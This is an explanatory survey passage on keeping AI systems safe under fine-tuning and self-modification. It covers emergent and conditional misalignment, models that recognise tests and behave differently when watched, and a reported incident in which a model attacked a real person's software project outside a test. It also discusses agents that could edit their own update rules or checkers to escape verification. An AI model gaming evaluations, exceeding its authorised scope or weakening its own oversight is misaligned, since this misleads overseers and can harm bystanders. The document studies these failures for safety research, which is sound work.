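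Repairing safety after fine-tuning may be easier than preserving it during fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed the shape of Llama 3 8B's loss by only 1.5% on harmful content, compared with 20% on general data. Its method uses this nearly unchanged shape to steer the model back towards its original safety behaviour. Guo and colleagues brought the share of harmful requests answered back to zero with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. This works like the recovery step in constrained reinforcement learning. The model is unsafe until it is repaired, which does no harm if nobody uses it before then.

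## What happens when the safety test is incomplete or the safe region moves?

Every method so far protects a measurable quantity, such as average cost, accuracy on a sample or the share of harmful requests a model refuses. If h(θ) is this quantity, a proof of invariance doesn't rule out harm that h doesn't measure. The proof also assumes that h stays the same function, although the world and the requirement can both change.

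### A change that no test detects

Suppose the scalar controller has a second parameter, m:

u = −kx + m(x³ − x)

The designer tests it at the states −1, 0 and 1, and requires the state to shrink by at least a tenth in one step. The new term is zero at all three states, so the measured h is still 0.81 − (1.2 − k)², whatever m is. If k = 1.2, longer test runs don't reveal the new term either, because the state reaches zero in one step and stays there.

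If training raises m from 0 to 0.9 while k stays at 1.2, every test score stays the same. But starting from x = 2, the new controller sends the state to 5.4 and then to 137, whereas the old one brought it to zero. Under the new controller, the state grows without limit from any starting point more than about 1.45 from zero.

Testing more states between −1 and 1 wouldn't reveal the problem. The state still shrinks by at least a tenth everywhere in that range, so even a formal proof for the whole range would succeed. The designer has to think of checking larger states.

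None of the methods described earlier would resist this change. The gradient of h with respect to m is zero, so a barrier condition never corrects m and a gradient projection does not restrict it. An optimiser that maximises the certified box would give m an unlimited range. Large networks have many directions like m. If 1,000 tests each record one number from a policy with 160,000 weights, at least 159,000 independent directions in weight space leave all the results unchanged to first order.

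### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on a narrow task can change behaviour unrelated to that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers consisted only of code with a security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

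Training on secure code had no similar effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers.

The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Most of the language-model experiments in the last section scored safety by how models answered such requests, so a model could score well and still give dangerous advice to people who asked harmless questions. Conversely, models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests didn't show the same broad misalignment.

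Later studies found the effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a single rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of low-rank adapter, is enough to cause the effect. The same review mentions a penalty on divergence from the original model that can avoid the broad effect, but such a penalty directly covers only the prompts on which the trainer computes it.

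The harm also varies across questions, so the result depends on which ones the testers choose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its scores on them afterwards. This might help testers choose questions likely to reveal a problem.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

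*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) contains a real counterpart to the parameter m. The paper tests several remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing the insecure code with harmless conversations, by asking the same kind of questions with and without a cue that resembles the training data. For the insecure code, the cue is an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

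| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The third row uses training data that had seemed harmless in the original study. Betley and colleagues also cite a finding that at least 75% of the code examples must be insecure to cause emergent misalignment. The first two rows suggest that a threshold like this depends on the test questions. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of one-fifth poisonous fish recipes and four-fifths ordinary recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were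 misaligned.

The last row is more encouraging, since later training on harmless data removed most of the misalignment even with the cue. But it is also a reason for caution about repairs like the one by Guo and colleagues, which used a few safety examples to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to zero. A stronger test would also use prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. A developer who knows which examples were harmful can do this easily, but if somebody has hidden a few bad examples in a large dataset, the developer doesn't know which cue to try.

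### Models that recognise tests

A cue can also be the test itself. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its test runs as tests. Let r₁ be its rate of unsafe behaviour in those runs and r₀ its rate in the others. The test then measures

r = qr₁ + (1 − q)r₀

If r₀ is 10%, r₁ is zero and q is 90%, the measured rate is 1%. If the model behaves in real use as it does in the runs it doesn't recognise, the true rate is 10%. Collecting more runs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Training could also raise h by raising q, without making the model safer in real use, and a barrier condition on h would allow this.

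Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a collection of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families tested. These figures don't measure whether a model uses this ability unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

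The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to deal with this problem after an incident in July 2026. During a hacking test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into the software project of a real person unconnected to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

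In the institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8% and 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models attacked far less often but suspected a test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. In the formula, a lower r could come from a lower r₀ or a higher q.

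Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed real people could be hurt, so r₁ may be higher than r₀. The sign of the error in h is then unknown, and subtracting a fixed safety margin may not correct it.

A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. The AISI results are therefore a reason to doubt low rates, but they don't show that the newer models attack people outside tests.

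Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable substitute for watching it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was real. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. A safety score based on the model's answers would have improved while its actions stayed the same. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

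### A safe region that moves

Even a perfect test can go out of date. Suppose the scalar system changes from x⁺ = 1.2x + u to x⁺ = 1.6x + u, perhaps because a machine part has worn down. The safe interval for the gain moves from 0.3–2.1 to 0.7–2.5. A gain of 0.5, which used to shrink the state by 30% at every step, now lets it grow by 10%. The learner has become unsafe without an update, so stopping training, which keeps a safe θ safe when the system doesn't change, doesn't help.

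If a(t) is the changing number, the barrier function becomes

h(k, t) = 0.81 − (a(t) − k)²

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the general condition for safe sets that move, in its case because obstacles do. Applied to parameters, it is

∂h/∂t + ∇h(θ, t)ᵀ dθ/dt ≥ −αh(θ, t)

The new first term is the rate at which h changes when θ is held fixed. At the edge of the safe set, θ must move at least as fast as the edge.

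Suppose a(t) rises steadily from 1.2 to 1.6 over four seconds, with α = 1 and a starting gain of 0.5. The gain can stay at 0.5 for about the first second. The condition then pushes it upward, and it ends at about 0.705, just inside the new interval. Without the new term, the gain would stay at 0.5 until the lower limit passed it after two seconds, and the correction would start too late.

This calculation requires knowing both a(t) and how fast it is changing. If the designer knows only that outside changes can lower h by at most M per second, the learner can assume the worst:

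∇h(θ, t)ᵀ dθ/dt ≥ −αh(θ, t) + M

A larger M keeps the learner further from the edge of the safe region, but if M is too large, there may be no permitted update that satisfies the condition. *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proves invariance for a shifting barrier if the barrier shifts slowly enough relative to how fast the system can respond.

Real updates are discrete, and *Efficient Transport-Driven Dynamic Safety Fields for Predictive Control* (2026) uses the condition

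hₙ₊₁(θₙ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)hₙ(θₙ)

The condition uses ρ in place of 1 − γ. The next parameters have to satisfy the next safety function, so the learner must know or predict that function before it updates. If the value of a jumps from 1.2 to 1.6 without warning and the gain can change by at most 0.1 per update, a learner with a gain of 0.5 needs two updates to become safe again. If the designer knows in advance that a could take either value, the learner can keep its gain between 0.7 and 2.1, which is safe for both values.

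The requirement can change too. If a regulator announces a stricter limit, the learner can meet both limits before the new one takes effect. But when people discover a kind of harm that nobody had thought to measure, h changes abruptly, and nobody could have bounded its rate of change beforehand.

### Checking again after each change

The main practical response is to verify the network again whenever its weights, its inputs or the requirement change. A full verification is slow, so Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, reuse as much of the previous one as possible. Their method splits the set of possible inputs into pieces and computes a guaranteed output range for each. After a small change, it keeps the same pieces instead of searching for new ones. It also verifies the network for a range of values around each weight,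 so updates within these ranges need no new calculation. Each range is five times as wide as the largest change per update. If only the last layer changes, the method reuses the output ranges computed for the earlier layers.

The test used a four-layer network that predicts human motion, with 100 neurons per hidden layer and about 22,000 weights. The predicted speeds and accelerations had to stay within set limits.

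| What changed | Average time, full check | Average time, with all shortcuts | Share of inputs verified, full check | Share of inputs verified, with all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11.6 s | 0.43 s | 93.7% | 93.1% |
| Last layer only | 11.4 s | 0.12 s | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Range of inputs | 11.2 s | 0.95 s | 99.9% | 97.0% |

The shortcuts reduced accuracy only slightly, but even the full check left about 6% of the inputs unverified when the weights changed. The network may be safe on those inputs too, but these runs didn't prove it. A robot that waited for each 0.43-second check could update all its weights only about twice a second. On an image classifier, checking time fell from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

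The speed-up depends on the weights and inputs changing slowly. It shrank when Wei and Liu made either change up to five times as fast, so the method helps least after a sudden shift, which is when a quick answer is most needed. If a check fails, the system has to stop until somebody repairs the network, and Wei and Liu leave how to repair it to later work.

Later methods reuse more of the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the tree of cases from the old network's proof and adapts it to the updated network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) instead keeps the network fixed while the requirement or the inputs change. It stores combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out and gives conditions under which they remain ruled out after the change. The paper also warns that the benefit of incremental methods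 depends strongly on the problem, and that some changes may require the verifier to redo much of the work.

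## Can a system that modifies itself be kept inside a safe set?

Checking a network again after every change works only if the checker itself stays the same and can evaluate whatever changed. An agent that takes part in its own training may undermine both conditions, depending on what it can affect:

| What the agent can affect | What this does to the control picture |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because an outside process updates it | The update rule, the number of parameters and h all stay fixed |
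| Its own training data | The disturbance d now depends on θ |
| Its update rule | The dynamics change, so proofs about the old rule no longer apply |
| Its architecture | The number and meaning of the parameters change |
| Its checker | The barrier function h changes |

The game against an adversary is more realistic when the agent influences its own data. In the earlier example, where the correction could undo only part of each push from the data, 46 pushes in the same direction made any gain unsafe. Random data would almost never produce such a run. But if the current policy determines the next batch of data, each update can lead to more data of the same kind, so a long run of pushes in one direction can occur without an adversary. A certified region still works in this case.

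Changes to the update rule are more serious. Suppose that in the same example the correction can cancel even the largest push, so every safe gain is viable. The agent then edits its update rule so that corrections have only 60% of their former effect. The edit doesn't immediately change the gain or the agent's behaviour, but now no gain is viable for more than 45 updates. Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue more generally in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that good behaviour now doesn't show that later corrections will still work. They include the update rule and the procedure for approving edits in the learner's state.

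Changing the architecture can add a parameter, such as m in the last section, that the old h does not depend on. Changing the checker can be worse. If the agent replaces the 1.2 in h(k) = 0.81 − (1.2 − k)² with 2, the new function is non-negative for gains from 1.1 to 2.9. Training can then satisfy the barrier condition at every update and still reach a gain of 2.9, where the state flips sign and grows by 70% at each time step.

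In principle, a designer could treat the code as part of the state and look for an invariant set of code and weights together. But most of the methods described earlier need a limit on how fast h can change, and there is no useful limit when one edited line can change a program's behaviour completely.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews what current systems can rewrite. Some revise only their prompts or memories, some alter small adapters to their weights, and some rewrite the code that surrounds the model. Gödel Agent, for example, rewrites the code that calls its language model but not the model itself. The review finds no established evidence that deployed language models can access and control their own weights. Even the most sophisticated of these systems rely on outside benchmarks to judge their changes, so part of the checker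 is still outside the agent.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

The oldest proposal, Schmidhuber's 2003 *Gödel machine*, requires a proof before every change. The machine starts with a program that solves problems and another that searches for proofs. Zhang and colleagues describe its axioms as covering its hardware, environment and rewards. It may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. If the axioms are consistent, every change it makes is optimal in this sense. But a change can still be unsafe if the utility function leaves out some kind of harm.

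Proofs about successors run into a problem with self-reference. Suppose an agent activates a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor acts only after proving that its action is safe. The agent can conclude from this that the successor's actions will be safe only if it assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the agent has to prove that its own system is sound.

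Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving that everything a successor proves in the same formal system is true. If a strong enough formal system can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but each generation then has to be weaker than the last.

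Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. They also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and deductive power never falls below a set level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean limiting which parts of its own code it can rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. All this work concerns idealised reasoners. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the problem more broadly as one of trust, since an agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

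### An error budget for unlimited updates

Practical systems usually test a change instead of proving that it is an improvement, so every acceptance carries some risk of error. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether this risk can stay bounded over an unlimited number of updates. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed change. Let δₙ be the probability that it accepts the nth proposal if that proposal is unsafe, and tₙ the probability if it is safe. The two requirements are

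Σδₙ < ∞ and Σtₙ = ∞

The first leaves a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change. The second means that the gate never stops accepting good ones.

Suppose that every proposal from the second onwards is unsafe and that errors are independent. With δₙ = 1/n, the expected number of errors is 6.5 after 1,000 proposals and 13.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. The probability of no errors after N proposals is 1/N, which falls to zero. With δₙ = 1/n², the expected number of errors never exceeds 0.645, and the probability of no errors always stays above 50%. A designer could raise that bound to 95% by using δₙ = 0.03/n².

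The difficulty is that a gate this strict may also reject almost every good change. Suppose it judges each proposal by a single score with a normal distribution, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. The best possible gate then gives:

| Proposal | Probability of accepting it if unsafe (1/n²) | Probability of accepting it if safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1% | 9.2% |
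| 100th | 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 1,000th | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Even if every proposal from the second onwards were safe, this gate would accept only about four of them, however long it ran.

Scrivens proves a general version. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap, then

tₙ ≤ Cδₙ^β

for a constant C and an exponent β below 1. A gate that accepts almost no unsafe changes can accept only a small range of scores, and few safe changes fall in that range. If δₙ shrinks as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, a suitable β makes the right-hand side add up to a finite number, so the gate can't meet both requirements. The proof assumes continuous parameters, distributions that stay the same from one proposal to the next, and a limit on how strongly any score can favour safe changes.

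The error rates δₙ = 1/(n ln² n) are an exception. Their sum is also finite, but they shrink so slowly that Σtₙ can be infinite. With these rates, the best gate in the example with normal distributions meets both requirements. Scrivens treats this as an edge case, but a designer can choose any error rates, so the theorem doesn't rule out such gates in general.

The limit for a finite number of proposals is more informative. If the error rates may add up to at most 1, the best gate in the example accepts at most about 9 of 100 safe proposals, 33 of 10,000, or 87 of a million. Scrivens contrasts this with a verifier that uses the same certificate as SafeOpt. It accepts every θ within distance r = m/L of a known safe θ₀, where m is the margin at θ₀ and L limits how fast the margin can change. This verifier never accepts an unsafe change, and at an acceptance rate of one half it would accept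 500,000 of a million proposals.

This comparison favours the verifier because all 500,000 changes are in one ball, and the system can never get further than r from where it started unless somebody certifies a new centre. The verifier is also a yes-or-no rule applied to one number, the distance from θ₀, but the theorem does not apply to it because no unsafe θ is inside the ball, so the overlap assumption fails. A gate's success depends on having enough information to separate some safe changes from all unsafe ones.

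More test runs can provide that information. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) gives each test a share of a finite error budget, which limits the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If the share for update n is δₙ = 0.03/n², and the candidate is the earlier one that fails 1% of its runs when the limit is 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,100 runs for the first update, 5,400 for the thousandth and 9,700 for the millionth. With that many runs, a candidate this good passes about half the time at every stage, so the gate meets both requirements. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the evidence about each change never gets stronger.

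The experiments are less conclusive than the theory. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifiers on a controller with 240 parameters, and none met the two requirements. But other features might have worked better, because the average scores of safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart in the three physical systems where Scrivens measured the gap. Scrivens also chained balls together, moving the centre 42 times while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model's parameters moved 234 times the radius of a single ball with no detected violation. This run used an estimated L, whereas the proven bound would allow only about two training steps per ball at that scale.

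A smaller test with GPT-2 shows the risk of estimating L. The model counted as safe while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below a limit. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimated L of 0.168 gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53. All 50 changes tested within the capped radius were safe, and 8 of the 100 tested outside it were unsafe. If any of those eight were within 97 of the centre, the estimate of L was too low.

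### Why no checker approves exactly the improvements

A statistical gate makes mistakes because its evidence is limited. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that even a checker with full access to an agent's code can't be *sound* (approve only improvements), be *complete* (approve every improvement) and always reach a decision. They treat agents as computer programs and give a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

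Suppose the current program p scores 0, and somebody proposes a program q that works as follows:

1. Run the checker on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the checker approves, output 0.
3. If the checker rejects, output 1.

A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the checker approves q, q scores 0 and isn't an improvement, so the checker is unsound. If it rejects q, q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the checker is incomplete.

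Making the checker random doesn't help. If a checker tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, a program could simulate every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, and that program would be a perfect checker that uses no randomness. Hiding the checker's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. An agent that sees many verdicts may also learn to predict them.

A sound but incomplete checker avoids the contradiction by rejecting q, which loses an improvement but does no harm. The Gödel machine works this way, since it accepts only changes that come with a proof. Moser and colleagues show that any such checker misses infinitely many real improvements. Certified regions are also incomplete when they exclude some safe policies, but a safety guarantee requires only soundness.

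The theorem also assumes that programs can run for any length of time. If the score counts only what a program does within a time limit, and there are finitely many proposals, the checker can run them all. The program q no longer works because it would have to run the checker, which takes longer than the limit. A neural network that does a fixed amount of computation per action also avoids the problem, at least when the requirement concerns a single action.

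But a time limit makes the test incomplete again. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on all of them. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes it solve one task quickly but give up on another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though every check of the measured score was correct. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

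### Limiting what the agent can learn to represent

An agent that changes its architecture can also lose the ability to learn reliably. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use a classifier that takes the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, so one of degree 19 can fit 20 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Raising the degree never makes the best fit worse, so an agent that judges changes only by how well they fit the training data can keep raising it until a good fit is no evidence of accuracy on new data.

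The usual measure of this flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from a finite sample is guaranteed to work for every data distribution if and only if the family of all models the agent could reach has a finite VC dimension. The condition applies to the whole family because infinitely many architectures can together fit anything, even if each one is simple.

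One proposal is to accept a change only if it passes two tests. The first requires the error on separate validation data to fall by more than the possible sampling error plus a minimum gain τ. The second requires the new model to stay inside a family of limited capacity, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 30%, the best model in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

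The result is only about learning, and a model of limited capacity can still be dangerous. It covers the worst possible distribution of data, so an agent that exceeds the limit may still learn well in practice. It also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, which is unrealistic for an agent that influences its own data.

### Keeping the checker out of reach

The two gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that something has to protect the gates, such as outside enforcement or another gate, which would then need protection too.

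Zhang and colleagues argue that no safeguard written inside a fully rewritable program is secure. Their program contains a complete description of itself and can edit any part of its own code, including the part that does the editing. To replace that part, it stores the new version as data, switches to running it, and then overwrites the old one. A built-in rule against unsafe changes doesn't help, because the program can also edit the code that enforces the rule. They conclude that a guaranteed safeguard has to be somewhere the program can't write.

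This is a good reason for outside enforcement, but it doesn't show that every self-modifying program will remove its safeguards. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and an editing rule chosen to reach the target program. A program whose editing rule never touches the safeguard will keep it. Safe control depends on the same distinction between what a system can do and what it will do. A car's steering can take it into a wall, and a safety proof only has to show that the controller won't steer it there. In a self-modifying program, however, the controller can also change, so an error in one edit can invalidate the safety proof for all later edits.

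Outside enforcement has limits too. A checker the agent can't edit may still test the wrong thing, and the agent may recognise the tests. The checker must also reject any new architecture it can't analyse, unless somebody extends the checker to handle it. The theorem of Moser and colleagues doesn't cover human reviewers, because they aren't computer programs, but they aren't necessarily reliable either.

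Restricting the kinds of change the agent can make avoids some of these problems. If it can change only its weights, and an outside program clips them to a certified box, it can't meaningfully alter the update rule, the architecture or the checker. However, it also can't make any improvement that requires leaving the box.

### Release gates with standing invariants

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) combines outside enforcement with restricted changes in a working system for running AI agents. Every new capability must pass tests written before the capability itself, and a fixed set of invariants must hold in every release. One invariant is an action filter, which prevents any action from taking effect without a single-use token from a control module.

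In the first version, the system can change only its own policy rules and has no way to express a change to the code that judges its proposals. It can make a rule stricter without human approval if the change passes the tests, but a person has to approve any loosening. In one demonstration, it lowered its threshold for notifying somebody from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. Strictness works like a Lyapunov function because it can move in only one direction without human approval. As a result, the system may become too cautious to be useful. The rule also assumes that blocking an action is always safe, which isn't true of a car that needs to brake.

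A later version can also improve its abilities. It accepts a change only if it produces a verified gain on fresh tests and can be undone in one step. In one run, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The system rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate.

Soni checked the main invariants by enumerating every reachable state of simplified models, which had between 8 and 291 states. Tests on deliberately broken versions confirmed that the checker could detect failures. The original invariants held through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. But the simplified models cover only the logic that connects the components, not the learned models. For the self-improvement gate, the enumeration shows that the acceptance rule works as written when its inputs are correct, but not that a measured gain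 is real. Soni also notes that all the results come from the project's own tests, and that six successful releases don't prove the next one will be safe.
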